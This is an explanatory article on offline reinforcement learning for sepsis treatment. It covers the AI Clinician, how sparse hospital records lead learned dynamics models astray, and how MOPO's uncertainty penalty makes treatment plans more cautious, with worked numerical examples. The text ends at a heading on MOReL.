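# Pessimism and uncertainty penalties for dynamics models learned from sparse clinical data

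## What does a model learn from patient records, and what do the records leave out?

Offline reinforcement learning is a family of computer methods for finding better decision rules from records of past decisions. In medicine, these are hospital records of each patient's state, the treatment clinicians gave, and what happened next. The learning is "offline" because the program has only a fixed set of records, the offline data, and cannot try treatments on patients to collect more. Some methods first fit a learned dynamics model, which predicts a patient's next state from the current state and treatment. They then use the model to search for a good policy, a rule that assigns a treatment to each patient state.

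The search is only as good as the predictions, which may be badly wrong for treatments that few patients received. Pessimistic methods therefore choose treatments using deliberately low estimates of their value, and lower those estimates further where the records are sparse. Many subtract an explicit uncertainty penalty. Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models*, describe the underlying difficulty as one of estimation, because the learner cannot explore and must estimate values reliably from limited and possibly biased data.

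### Sepsis in four-hour steps

Sepsis, a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ failure, has become a standard test case. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, cite World Health Organization figures of 48.9 million cases and 11 million deaths in 2017, almost a fifth of all deaths worldwide. Clinicians in intensive care must repeatedly decide how much intravenous fluid to give, and how much of a vasopressor, a drug such as norepinephrine that raises blood pressure. Too little treatment can leave the organs short of blood, too much fluid is also harmful, and clinicians disagree about the balance. That disagreement is useful for training a model, because the records would offer no treatments to compare if every clinician treated patients the same way.

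The best-known attempt to learn the balance from records is the AI Clinician, described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built it from MIMIC-III, an open, anonymised database of 61,532 intensive-care admissions to a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. They selected 17,083 adult sepsis admissions, took up to 72 hours of data around the onset of each case, and divided the data into four-hour steps.

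They then treated each stay as a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical framework for repeated decisions whose results depend partly on chance. At each step, the patient's state summarises vital signs, laboratory values, age and so on. The clinician gives a treatment, and the patient moves to a new state. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and treatment.

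A treatment here combines one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels, which gives 25 options. The lowest level of each is no dose, and the other four are quartiles of the doses clinicians gave.

| Level | Fluid over four hours (mL) | Highest vasopressor dose (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
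| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

The reward is the number the search tries to maximize. Komorowski and colleagues gave +100 at the end of a course if the patient survived (to 90 days, in the Boston data) and −100 if the patient died, with no rewards earlier in the course. A discount factor, γ, shrinks rewards that arrive later. They set it at a mild 0.99 per step, so survival eighteen steps away counts for about 83 points.

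From these pieces come the two quantities that everything later depends on. The value of a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward expected from that state onwards under a given policy. The Q-value, Q(s,a), is the same total after a given first treatment a, with the policy in charge afterwards. One equation ties them together:

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s′ | s,a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. R(s′) is the reward for arriving in s′, and P(s′ | s,a) is the probability of arriving there from state s under treatment a. P is the learned dynamics model, the only term on the right-hand side that has to come from patient data. The designers choose R and γ, and the equation determines V once there is a policy.

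In an invented example, clinicians gave treatment a in state s 40 times. The patient moved 30 times to a state worth 80 points and 10 times to a state worth 20, so the estimated probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. With no immediate reward and a discount factor of 0.99, Q(s,a) is 0.99 × (0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20), or about 64.

### How the AI Clinician filled in its table

A patient's 48 recorded variables never repeat exactly, so counting what happened to similar patients requires first deciding which patients are similar. Komorowski and colleagues used k-means clustering, which sorts data points into a chosen number of groups so that each point lies near the average of its group. They chose 750 groups and added two end states, death and discharge. More groups would have described patients more finely, but they avoided using more than 1,000 because many would then have held very few patients. *ICU-Sepsis*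 (2024), a public benchmark built the same way, makes the same compromise. It removes some problematic states and adds others to mark the end of a course, which leaves 716.

The program then estimated the dynamics by counting how often each next state followed each combination of state and treatment in the training set (13,666 patients, 80% of the total) and turning the counts into proportions. The team discarded transitions seen fewer than five times and restricted the choice of treatments to those that clinicians gave fairly often. This restriction is already a crude form of pessimism, since it rules out a treatment for lack of evidence rather than because patients did badly on it.

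Policy iteration was used to compute a policy from the table. This method starts from a random policy, calculates the value of every state under it, switches each state to the treatment with the highest Q-value, and repeats until the policy stops changing. The goal is to find a policy that outperforms the behaviour policy, which is the treatment pattern of the clinicians in the records.

Grouping patients hides the differences between those in the same group, and the Markov assumption discards the history that led each patient there. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), who rebuilt the AI Clinician from its public code in *Trajectory Inspection*, point out that vasopressors act within half an hour. A four-hour step can therefore blur cause and effect. In a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and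 colleagues (2019) concede that four hours is coarse but defend it as a first trade-off between the amount of data and the ability to follow sudden changes. Yu and Huang kept the 5 by 5 grid but used one-hour steps and 14,012 patients from the same database, while Ji and colleagues' cohort had 20,090 admissions.

The 2018 team deliberately excluded patients whose care clinicians had apparently withdrawn. These patients had received vasopressors, had been taken off them by the end of the data window, and died within a day of the window's end. The last treatment decisions for these patients no longer aimed at survival, so including them would have put spurious treatments into the policy.

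In the 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues checked the learned table against real patients by simulating 2.5 million patient courses, or rollouts, under the clinicians' own treatment pattern. Simulated mortality was 22.47% against a real 22.5%, and the average course lasted 14.51 steps against 14.42. This match is weak evidence that the table is suitable for the search, which needs predictions under a *different* treatment pattern, and the check does not test those. A table of observed frequencies, run forward under the observed treatment pattern, will reproduce the average course of the records behind it almost by construction.

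### Where the records run thin

A table of 750 states by 25 treatments has 18,750 cells. The 13,666 training patients have a mean course of 14.42 steps, which gives roughly 197,000 recorded steps, or 10.5 per cell. A smaller data set of, say, 85,000 steps would give 4.5 per cell. Both averages overstate how well the data cover the table, because each cell needs probabilities for 752 possible next states. The full table has about 14 million probabilities, and 197,000 steps can make at most one in seventy of them nonzero.

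The steps are also spread unevenly. Twenty of the 25 treatments include a vasopressor, but only 35% of the Boston patients received one during the 72 hours. In the team's second database, used for testing and drawn from 128 American hospitals, clinicians gave vasopressors 17% of the time. The share was probably somewhat higher in the Boston training data, but if it was the same, the 15,000 cells with a vasopressor would average about two steps each, and the 3,750 cells without one would average more than forty.

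There are ordinary clinical reasons for this. Clinicians follow guidelines, which push similar patients towards similar treatment. They avoid what they believe to be harmful, so a patient with normal blood pressure hardly ever gets a high dose of norepinephrine. And they rarely leave an unstable patient undertreated: when blood pressure is collapsing, almost nobody waits eight hours to see what happens. The gaps therefore lie exactly where a wrong decision could do most damage, and an empty cell is often empty *because* experienced people thought the treatment a bad idea. (Reasons for treatment that never reach the record are a separate problem, which larger numbers of similar records do not cure.)

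Ji and colleagues describe a state in their replication that appeared 632 times in the training data. Its clinical measurements were mostly normal apart from a mildly raised white cell count. The most common treatment, given 161 times, was 30 mL of fluid and no vasopressor, about enough to keep an intravenous line open. The learned policy assigned 848 mL of fluid plus a moderate vasopressor dose, a combination that clinicians had chosen 6 times, which was enough to pass the safeguards against rare treatments. In 15 states, the policy chose a treatment that clinicians had given at most 1% of the time.

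The AI Clinician's developers had argued in their reply that this should not be a worry, because the system does not suggest decisions that clinicians almost never took. In 513 of the 750 states, they wrote, its recommended treatment accounted for more than 5% of what clinicians did. But in the other 237 states, nearly a third, it accounted for 5% or less. An average state has about 263 recorded visits, so a treatment chosen in 5% of them was recorded only about 13 times.

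Statisticians studied this problem long before reinforcement learning was applied to medicine. They call a policy that adapts to the patient over time a dynamic treatment regime. Their methods commonly assume positivity, which means that every treatment had some chance of being given, whatever the patient's history. Formally, the behaviour policy must satisfy π(a | s) > 0 for every history s and treatment a. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *POLAR* that clinical guidelines and physician preferences often violate this assumption in real records.

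The related idea that matters most for a learned policy is coverage, meaning how well the records contain the state and treatment pairs that the policy would reach. Coverage requires less than positivity in that a policy that never gives high-dose vasopressors to stable patients needs no data on that combination. It requires more in that the pairs the policy does reach must actually appear in the records. A treatment that clinicians choose 1% of the time satisfies positivity, but in a state with 263 visits it will appear only two or three times on average, and about one time in fourteen it will not appear at all. Coverage also depends on the policy. A policy that copies the clinicians has good coverage automatically, but it must depart from their habits to improve on them, and every departure reduces coverage.

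### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose that 5,000 patients in the same recorded state received the same treatment and 20% of them died. We would then know the death rate for that state and treatment to within about a percentage point, but we couldn't tell whether the next patient would die. This is aleatoric uncertainty, the variation in outcomes that would remain however many records we had.

Now suppose that only six patients received the treatment and all six survived. The true death rate might be close to zero, but it might also be 20%, since at that rate six patients in a row would survive about 26% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, six survivors out of six rule out only death rates above roughly 39%, while 161 out of 161 would rule out any rate above 2%. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data, and more records would reduce it.

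The squared standard error of a death rate p estimated from n patients is p(1 − p)/n, which reflects both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The numerator is the aleatoric part, the variation in outcomes from patient to patient, and it does not shrink with more data. Dividing by n gives the epistemic part. At a true death rate of 20%, the typical error is about 16 percentage points with six patients and 3 points with 161. A treatment can easily have high uncertainty of one kind and low uncertainty of the other. A risky drug that thousands of patients have received has variable outcomes but well-known odds, while a rarely used drug may appear to have consistent outcomes because the only six patients who received it happened to do well.

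Zhang and colleagues define random noise and model uncertainty separately. In one of their worked cases, the next state equals a learned function of the history and treatment plus a random noise term, which stays in the model however good the fit is. They measure uncertainty with a bound on the distance between the estimated transition probabilities and the true ones.

In a table like the AI Clinician's, epistemic uncertainty is easy to see because every cell comes with its count. Newer models mostly lack such counts. Many are now called medical world models, and the field is young. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models in healthcare*, screened 1,455 records, found 14 studies that met their strict definition, and judge most current work retrospective, task-specific or preclinical. *Medical world models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the core of such a model as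 the same conditional probability, the next state given the current state and treatment, usually with a neural network in place of the table. A neural network has no blank cells, so it returns a next state for any patient and any dose, whether the training data held thousands of similar cases or none.

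## Why do treatment plans go wrong where the data are thin?

A neural network that returns a prediction for every patient and every dose does no damage until a program uses it to choose treatments. In an invented example, 400 patients with low blood pressure received a low dose of a drug, 100 received a medium dose and 4 received a high dose. For each dose, the learned dynamics model uses the share of patients who became stable as its estimate of the chance that the dose will make a patient stable. The last column gives the true chances, which nobody could know from the records alone.

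| Dose | Patients | Became stable | Estimated chance | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 320 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Medium | 100 | 84 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| High | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

A planner that treats the estimates as correct gives every patient the high dose. The model predicts that all of them will become stable, but the true rate is 60%, compared with 83% on the medium dose, which is the best of the three.

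The problem starts with the high-dose estimate, which is based on only four patients. If the true chance of becoming stable is 0.60, all four will become stable 13% of the time (0.6⁴), so this result would be lucky but not extraordinary. The typical error of the estimate is 2 percentage points for the low dose, 4 for the medium and 24 for the high. With four patients, the estimate can only be 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 or 1, and even the closest of these is 10 percentage points from the true value.

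With four patients, the estimate for the high dose is too low slightly more often than it is too high. But an underestimate does no harm here, because the planner then does not choose the high dose, which is the right decision anyway.

### The search picks the luckiest error

A planner compares estimates and acts on the highest, so overestimates tend to become treatments and underestimates tend to drop out of sight. This is the winner's curse known from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overrated the goods. It appears even if every single estimate Q̂(a) is right on average:

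average of [max Q̂(a)] ≥ max Q(a)

If we drew the same 504 patients afresh many times, the dose the planner picks would have an average estimated chance of about 0.86 but an average true chance of about 0.79. Giving everybody the low dose, without planning, would achieve 0.80.

The risk of choosing a dose that only looks good grows with the number of doses compared. If five doses each have four patients and a true chance of success of 0.60, at least one will have a perfect record half of the time. With twenty such doses, this happens 94% of the time. Requiring a minimum number of patients only partly helps. With six patients per dose instead of four, at least one of the twenty doses would still have a perfect record 62% of the time.

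*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (Park, Sivaraman and Perer, 2024) summarises an early criticism of the AI Clinician, made by Jeter and colleagues in 2019, that concerns severely ill patients. Many of these patients die, so the usual treatments have consistently poor results in the records, while the rarer treatments have noisy estimates, some of them high. A search for the highest value will therefore tend to choose rare treatments for these patients, for whom a mistake is most dangerous.

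Ji and colleagues, whose replication of the AI Clinician recommended some very rare treatments, also compared rollouts with the medical notes. One woman was recovering well from heart bypass surgery, and her clinicians had already reduced or stopped her fluids and vasopressors. The learned policy restarted both at larger doses. In two of the five rollouts, the model predicted that she would leave intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors. Most of the rollouts ended in discharge while she was still on the drug, whereas clinicians would first wean her off it and monitor her. Another patient, who had lung cancer, died of respiratory failure, yet every rollout from that patient's starting state ended in survival. Ji and colleagues looked for extreme cases, so these two cases don't show how common such errors are. They also traced part of the model's bias towards discharge to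 the way the records had been prepared, which is a separate problem from sparse data.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the general problem "model exploitation", meaning that the more a program plans inside a flawed model, the more it may exploit the flaws. The program does this without intent, because it searches for high scores and some of the model's high scores are wrong.

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), which proposed an uncertainty penalty as the solution, explains why the problem is worse with offline data. A program that could experiment would try the high dose on more patients. About six of the next ten would become stable, so its estimate would fall to about 10 out of 14, or 0.71, and it would switch to the medium dose. With a fixed set of records, the estimate stays at 1.00.

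### How errors add up over a patient's course

Sepsis treatment involves a dozen or more decisions, and a wrong value in one state spreads to others because the Q-value of a treatment depends on the values of the states it leads to. In the example, the model's best value for a patient with low blood pressure is 1.00, which would mean that the high dose rescues every such patient. An earlier treatment that lets blood pressure fall therefore looks harmless.

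We can state exactly how one-step errors combine. Suppose a course of treatment lasts H steps and ends in an outcome between 0 and 1, such as survival, with no other rewards and no discounting. Let P(s′ | s,a) be the true probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and P̂(s′ | s,a) the model's estimate. V(s′) is the true value of s′, the chance of a good outcome for a real patient in s′ who follows the policy for the remaining steps.

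Now imagine courses that are part simulation and part reality. For the first k steps the patient moves as the model predicts, and after that as a real patient would. Call the expected outcome W(k). Then W(0) is the policy's real value and W(H) is its value in the model. The gap between them is

W(H) − W(0) = [W(1) − W(0)] + [W(2) − W(1)] + … + [W(H) − W(H−1)]

because every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum collapses like a telescope, hence the name "telescoping identity".

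Take two neighbouring terms, W(k+1) and W(k). Both use the model for the first k steps, so the patient arrives in the same spread of states. At the next step, W(k+1) uses P̂ and W(k) uses P. From then on both follow reality, so whichever state s′ the patient lands in is worth V(s′). For a patient in state s on treatment a, the two therefore differ by

g(s,a) = Σ [P̂(s′ | s,a) − P(s′ | s,a)] × V(s′)

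The gap is the sum of these one-step errors over the H steps, each averaged over the states and treatments that the policy reaches *in the model*. Yu and colleagues give the same result for discounted rewards, where errors at later steps count for less.

We can't calculate g because the true values V are unknown, but when V lies between 0 and 1, g is at most the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, and it equals the largest amount by which the model can misstate the probability of any event. (Yu and colleagues don't halve the sum, so their figure is twice as large for the same disagreement.) Two days of treatment in four-hour steps gives 12 steps. If the distance is 0.05 at each step, the total gap can be as large as 12 × 0.05 = 0.6, so a policy that saves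 30% of patients could appear to save 90%.

The real gap can come close to that. Suppose that at each step the model predicts that a stable patient is certain to stay stable, when the true chance is 0.95, and that a patient who becomes unstable dies. The model then predicts that everyone survives all 12 steps, but only 0.95¹², or 54%, do, so the gap is 0.46. It is smaller than 0.6 because an error at an early step matters less when the patient might have died later anyway.

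The planner compares many policies and keeps the one with the highest value in the model, which favours policies whose errors are mostly positive. These errors add up, whereas errors with random signs would partly cancel. Twelve independent errors of 0.05, each as likely to be positive as negative, typically add up to about 0.17 in either direction. A worst-case bound that would be far too pessimistic for a randomly chosen policy is therefore less so for an optimised one.

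Models that predict continuous measurements, such as blood pressure or lactate, can also drift. Each prediction becomes the input to the next, so an error at one step carries over and the following step adds its own. If a step adds an error of at most ε and can stretch an existing error by a factor L, the error after H steps is at most

ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

which for L above 1 grows roughly like ε × L^H/(L − 1), the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives. Over 12 steps the total is about 5ε if L is 0.8, 12ε if L is 1 and 40ε if L is 1.2. A body that returns to normal after a disturbance probably resembles the first case, and a patient sliding into shock the last. Drift can also carry a rollout into states unlike any in the records, where the one-step errors themselves are larger.

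### Why accuracy on held-out records does not settle the matter

Developers usually test a dynamics model on held-out records, from patients whose data weren't used to fit it. This is a sound test for ordinary prediction tasks. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the standard guarantee that, with n held-out cases, the measured error rate of a fixed classifier is within √(ln(2/δ)/2n) of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, that is 4.3 percentage points. But the guarantee only covers future cases that resemble the held-out ones, and a new treatment policy is designed to produce different cases.

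In the three-dose example, the model's error is zero for the 400 patients on the low dose, 1 percentage point for the 100 on the medium dose and 40 points for the 4 on the high dose. The average error over all patients is about half a point, so the model would look excellent. But under a policy that always gives the high dose, the error is 40 points for every patient, nearly eighty times the average.

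*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) reviews results that depend on a "concentrability" coefficient, which is the largest ratio, over all policies, between how often a policy reaches a state and treatment pair and how often the behaviour policy does. The average error under a new policy can be up to that many times the average error on the records. Here the coefficient is 504/4, or 126. If a policy can reach a pair that the behaviour policy never produces, the coefficient is infinite, and the held-out error then puts no limit on the error the planner might encounter.

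A model can even predict well without having learned what treatment does. Park and colleagues trained 81 dynamics models on hourly data from 33,779 intensive-care patients to predict changes in three measures of severity, including the SOFA score, which grades organ failure. They then gave the models the true doses, doses of zero, or real doses shuffled at random. The prediction errors barely changed, differing by at most 0.05 standard deviations for two of the measures and 0.1 for SOFA.

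Park and colleagues suspect that the clinicians' choices varied too little to make a measurable difference to outcomes, but they acknowledge that their models may have failed to learn from the doses. Either explanation is a problem for a planner, because if shuffling the doses leaves a model's accuracy unchanged, that accuracy is no evidence that the model can distinguish good doses from bad ones.

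*PatientWM* (Kan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this limit explicitly. It defines the model's target as the transitions observed in clinical practice, not a law of how patients respond to an intervention.

In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) directly compared the accuracy of models with the performance of the resulting policies. They built four sepsis models, trained a treatment policy in each, and compared the policies using three off-policy estimates, which use past records to estimate how a policy that was never used would have performed. The most accurate model had an average one-step error of 0.292, against 0.316 for the least accurate. Its policy scored highest of the four on two of the estimates and lowest on the third. Wu and colleagues still see a tendency for better models to give better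 policies. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because there were only four models and the estimates disagreed.

### An early sepsis model and its hand-made caution

Raghu, Komorowski and Singh met most of these difficulties in one short project, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2018). They wanted to replace the AI Clinician's 750 groups with a model that predicts the measurements themselves. They divided the records of 17,898 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III into four-hour steps, with the usual 25 treatments, and trained models to predict the change in a patient's state from the current and three previous steps. The reward was +15 for survival and −15 for death, with smaller amounts at intermediate steps for changes in SOFA and lactate.

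They compared four kinds of model on held-out data:

| Model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Recurrent neural network | 0.122 |
| Feedforward neural network | 0.171 |
| Linear regression | 0.195 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.220 |

The recurrent network had by far the lowest average error, but the researchers rejected it because its predictions were poor near the beginning of a patient's course. They were very accurate later on, so the average did not show the problem. The researchers chose the plain feedforward network instead. The Bayesian network, the only one of the four that gave a full range of possible predictions instead of a single best guess, had the largest error.

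They tested the chosen network over time by starting it from a real patient's first recorded state, supplying the clinicians' actual treatments and letting it run. The simulated SOFA score only sometimes followed the real trend, and accuracy worsened as the rollouts grew longer. They thought the model might be good enough to help find better policies, but said it needed further work.

The policy search began from a network trained to imitate the clinicians. The program simulated rollouts of 10 steps, or 40 hours, and made small changes to the policy to increase reward without straying too far from clinical practice. Raghu and colleagues kept the policy close to clinical practice mainly so that people could interpret it, but doing so also limits how far a search can exploit the model's errors.

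They also knew that the model was less accurate for the mildest and the most severe cases, because very sick patients varied a great deal and mild cases gave it little signal to learn from. So they tried blends that used the learned policy at some levels of severity and the clinicians' policy at others. The table gives two off-policy estimates of each blend's value. The first reweights real patient courses to match the policy, and the second combines this reweighting with predicted values.

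| Low SOFA | Medium SOFA | High SOFA | Reweighted | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Learned | Learned | 10.8 | 11.5 |
| Learned | Learned | Clinicians | 11.7 | 11.8 |
| Clinicians | Learned | Clinicians | 12.1 | 12.8 |
| Learned | Clinicians | Learned | 7.63 | 7.58 |
| Clinicians | Clinicians | Clinicians | 10.2 | 9.87 |

The best blend uses the learned policy only at medium severity, and the worst uses it only at the two extremes, as one would expect if planning does harm where the model is poor. But the table has no margins of error, and a third estimate, based on predicted values alone, ranged only from 9.33 to 9.36 across all five policies, below the average reward of 9.90 that patients actually received. Raghu and colleagues concluded only that it "may be possible" to say the blend improves on current practice, which seems about right.

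Their blending was caution by hand, in three broad bands of severity. An uncertainty penalty makes the adjustment separately for each state and treatment.

### What recent rollouts of real patients show

Xu, Konz and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models*, measured the growth of error directly. Each model processed half of a patient's stay, then predicted nine vital signs for eight steps, using its own predictions and the recorded doses as input. Their model, PhysioWorld, forces each drug's predicted effect to go in the direction expected from pharmacology. It had the lowest error throughout, but its error still rose from 8.52 to 10.28 (root-mean-square error, averaged over the vital signs, each in its own units).

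Part of this rise occurs because the distant future is harder to predict. A fairer measure is each model's advantage over "carry-forward", which predicts that nothing changes. Over the eight steps, PhysioWorld kept nearly all of this advantage, while two strong general-purpose forecasters, PatchTST and Chronos-2, lost about a third of theirs.

That experiment used the clinicians' own doses, so it measures how errors accumulate but not the effect of changing the policy. Xu and colleagues tested a change of dosing separately, on single-step predictions. They trained models on patients from one end of the range of vasopressor use and tested them on patients from the other. PatchTST beat carry-forward on ordinary held-out records (an error of 8.93 against 10.57) but did worse after the shift in dosing (12.15 against 10.83). Smaller training sets may account for some of the loss in accuracy, but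 PatchTST still beat carry-forward when the shift was in patients' ages (9.68 against 10.86). Xu and colleagues attribute most of the loss to confounding, since a high dose in the records also indicates a sicker patient.

Longer simulations drift in ways that a single-step test would hardly reveal. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) reports sixteen simulated 14-day courses for each of 670 held-out patients, in which discrepancies built up gradually. In the simulations, 40% of breathing-support episodes had no recorded end before the patient left intensive care or the 14 days ran out, compared with 11% for the real patients.

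A small programming error can grow in the same way. *ICare-DT* (2026), which describes a forecasting model for intensive care, reports that an earlier version labelled every simulated hour one row too early. When the program fed simulated physiology back into the model, it counted a single dose twice before the effect wore off. In toy models with sustained dosing, the error inflated the average response over 12 hours by up to 38%.

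One way to reduce the accumulation of errors is to train a model on its own rollouts, so that it learns to predict from imperfect inputs. *ChronoMedicalWorld* (2026) does this by running the model forward from many points in each patient's history and penalising its errors at every step, with the earliest steps weighted most heavily. The paper reports that this mattered more for multi-step accuracy than any single choice of architecture. But each rollout has to be compared with a real course, and the records contain only the courses that followed the treatments patients actually received.

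## How does an uncertainty penalty make the plan cautious?

An uncertainty penalty changes the quantity that the planner maximises. In place of the reward r(s,a) for giving treatment a in state s, it uses a penalised reward:

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λu(s,a)

Here u(s,a) measures how uncertain the learned dynamics model's prediction is for treatment a in state s, and the penalty weight λ sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of uncertainty. The search still looks for the highest total, but it now chooses a treatment with few records only if its predicted reward exceeds that of the alternatives by enough to offset its larger penalty.

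In the three-dose example, a natural choice of u is one over the square root of the number of cases, because the error of an average shrinks at that rate. With λ at 0.6, the scores are:

| Dose | Patients | Estimated chance | Penalty | Score | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Medium | 100 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| High | 4 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

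The planner now picks the medium dose, which is the best of the three. Over many fresh draws of the same 504 patients, it would almost never choose the high dose and would choose the low and medium doses about equally often, because the medium dose's extra penalty of 0.03 exactly cancels its real advantage over the low dose. The average true chance of its choice would be about 0.815, compared with 0.79 without the penalty. Always giving the medium dose would achieve 0.83, so the planner's caution loses about 0.015.

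The high dose still scores 0.70, above its true chance of 0.60, so the penalty changed the decision without fully correcting the estimate. A good choice only requires the best treatment to score highest. A guarantee requires that no score exceed the true value, which is much harder to achieve.

When a course involves several treatments, the penalty enters the equation for the Q-value at every step:

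Q̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λu(s,a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s,a) × Ṽ(s′)

The value of the next state, Ṽ(s′), already includes later penalties, so uncertainty late in a course of treatment also lowers the value of the earlier treatments that lead there. Suppose that treatment A leaves 10% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B leaves 50%, and that all other patients are stable, a state worth 1.00. Without a penalty, low blood pressure is also worth 1.00, because the model predicts that the high dose rescues everyone, so A and B tie. With the penalty, low blood pressure is worth 0.78, so A scores 0.98 and B scores 0.89 (ignoring discounting and any penalties on A and B themselves). The AI Clinician's minimum count is cruder because it doesn't distinguish between a treatment with six cases and one with six hundred once both pass the threshold.

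### MOPO step by step

The penalised reward in this form comes from MOPO, which Yu and colleagues published in 2020. They adapted MBPO, a method for programs that can experiment, to work from a fixed set of records. For patients, the procedure would run as follows.

1. Fit an ensemble of neural networks to the records, each trained separately. Given a state and a treatment, each network returns a normal distribution for the next state and the reward, which means a best guess and a spread around it.
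2. Pick a state from the records, let the current policy choose a treatment, draw the next state from the model, and repeat for a few steps.
3. Subtract λu(s,a) from the predicted reward at each simulated step.
4. Store the simulated steps, update the policy using a mixture of simulated and recorded steps, and return to step 2 with the new policy.

Prediction errors accumulate during a rollout, so the rollouts need to be short. Together they can still cover the whole course of the illness if they start from different recorded states. For example, one might start from a patient's fourth hour in intensive care and another from a different patient's fortieth.

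Yu and colleagues set u to the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicted, rather than the average, to be more conservative. This is one of several ways to compute u. It mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, so it also penalizes a treatment whose results are variable but well documented.

MOPO was tested on simulated robots using D4RL, a public benchmark in which random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The table gives averages over three robots. "Close to the data" refers to BRAC-v, which uses no dynamics model and penalises a policy for departing from the recorded behaviour.

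| Source of the records | Model, no penalty | Model with penalty | Close to the data | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random behaviour | 14.6 | 20.2 | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| One half-trained policy | 15.3 | 29.4 | 53.0 | 23.9 |
| Everything tried during training | 39.8 | 53.2 | 15.9 | 20.5 |
| Expert plus weaker policy | 24.4 | 43.9 | 37.6 | 51.4 |

The penalty improved the average for every kind of data and helped in 11 of the 12 tests, though results often varied widely between training runs. It did best on the varied data collected during training. On records from a single half-trained policy, staying close to the data worked far better. Yu and colleagues suspect that the actions in those records varied too little for the model to generalise. Hospital records are probably more like those records than like the varied training data, because guidelines limit the variety of treatment.

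Two further tests show that a plan can do better by leaving the data than by repeating the best course in it. In one, the records came from a simulated cheetah that had learned to run, and the new task was to jump. The best recorded course scored 1,809 on the new task, the model without a penalty scored 2,971, and MOPO scored 4,017. In the other, the records came from a four-legged robot that had learned to run straight ahead, and the new task was to run at an angle. The model without a penalty scored only 14, while MOPO scored 2,531, somewhat better than the best recorded course at 2,312.

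### Why the penalised value can serve as a lower bound

The argument for the penalty takes two lines and starts from the telescoping identity, in which the one-step errors g(s,a) along simulated courses add up to the gap between model value and real value. Turned round, it reads:

true value = model value − average total of g(s,a)

Now suppose that λu(s,a) is at least as large as the error g(s,a) for every state and treatment. Replacing g with λu subtracts at least as much, so

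true value ≥ model value − average total of λu(s,a) = penalised value

The last equality holds by definition because the penalised value is the total of r − λu along simulated courses. So if u is large enough, no policy can score higher in the penalised model than it would with real patients. Because the averages are taken over simulated courses, a program can add up the penalties without knowing which states real patients would reach.

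The remaining step is to find a λ and a u that are large enough. Nobody can calculate g itself, so Yu and colleagues replace it with an upper bound based on the distance between the model's next-state probabilities and the true ones. For an outcome between 0 and 1 with no other rewards, g is at most the total variation distance, so a u that is at least this large works with λ = 1.

For rewards of up to r_max at every step, the general formula is λ = γ × r_max/(1 − γ), using the unhalved distance. With the AI Clinician's rewards of ±100 and discount factor of 0.99, this gives a λ of 9,900, which is far too large for a system whose outcomes all lie between −100 and +100. The formula allows for a reward of 100 at every step, but the AI Clinician gives only one reward, at the end. Accounting for this lowers λ to 99.

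Total variation can also treat a small error as a large one. If a model predicts a lactate level of exactly 2.1 and the true next value is exactly 2.0, the predicted and true distributions don't overlap, so the distance between them is as large as it can be. Yu and colleagues offer an alternative that counts a near miss as a small error, but it assumes that similar states have similar values. This assumption is generally impossible to check, so they prefer total variation unless something is already known about the problem.

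A second result compares the policy that the planner chooses, π̂, with any other policy π. Let U(π) be the average total of u along the simulated courses of π, and suppose that λu bounds the errors in both directions. Then

true(π̂) ≥ penalised(π̂) ≥ penalised(π) ≥ true(π) − 2λU(π)

The first step is the lower bound just proved. The second holds because the planner picked the policy with the highest penalised value. The third holds because the model may underestimate the value of π by up to λU(π), and the penalty subtracts another λU(π).

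Any policy can be substituted for π, including the clinicians' own. Their usual treatments are well represented in the records, so U should be small, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the learned policy should do at least about as well as the behaviour policy. The shortfall this permits can still be clinically large. If the penalty on the clinicians' treatments averages 0.01 per step over 12 steps, λU is 0.12, and the guarantee allows a shortfall of twice that, or 0.24. If clinicians save 78% of patients, a policy that saves 54% would satisfy the guarantee.

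The proof also assumes that u is large enough to cover the model's error for every state and treatment. A planner that searches many policies will tend to find the places where u is too small, for the same reason that it found the lucky high dose. At a minimum, the penalty has to cover the errors along the treatment courses that the chosen policy produces.

### MOReL ends the rollout instead

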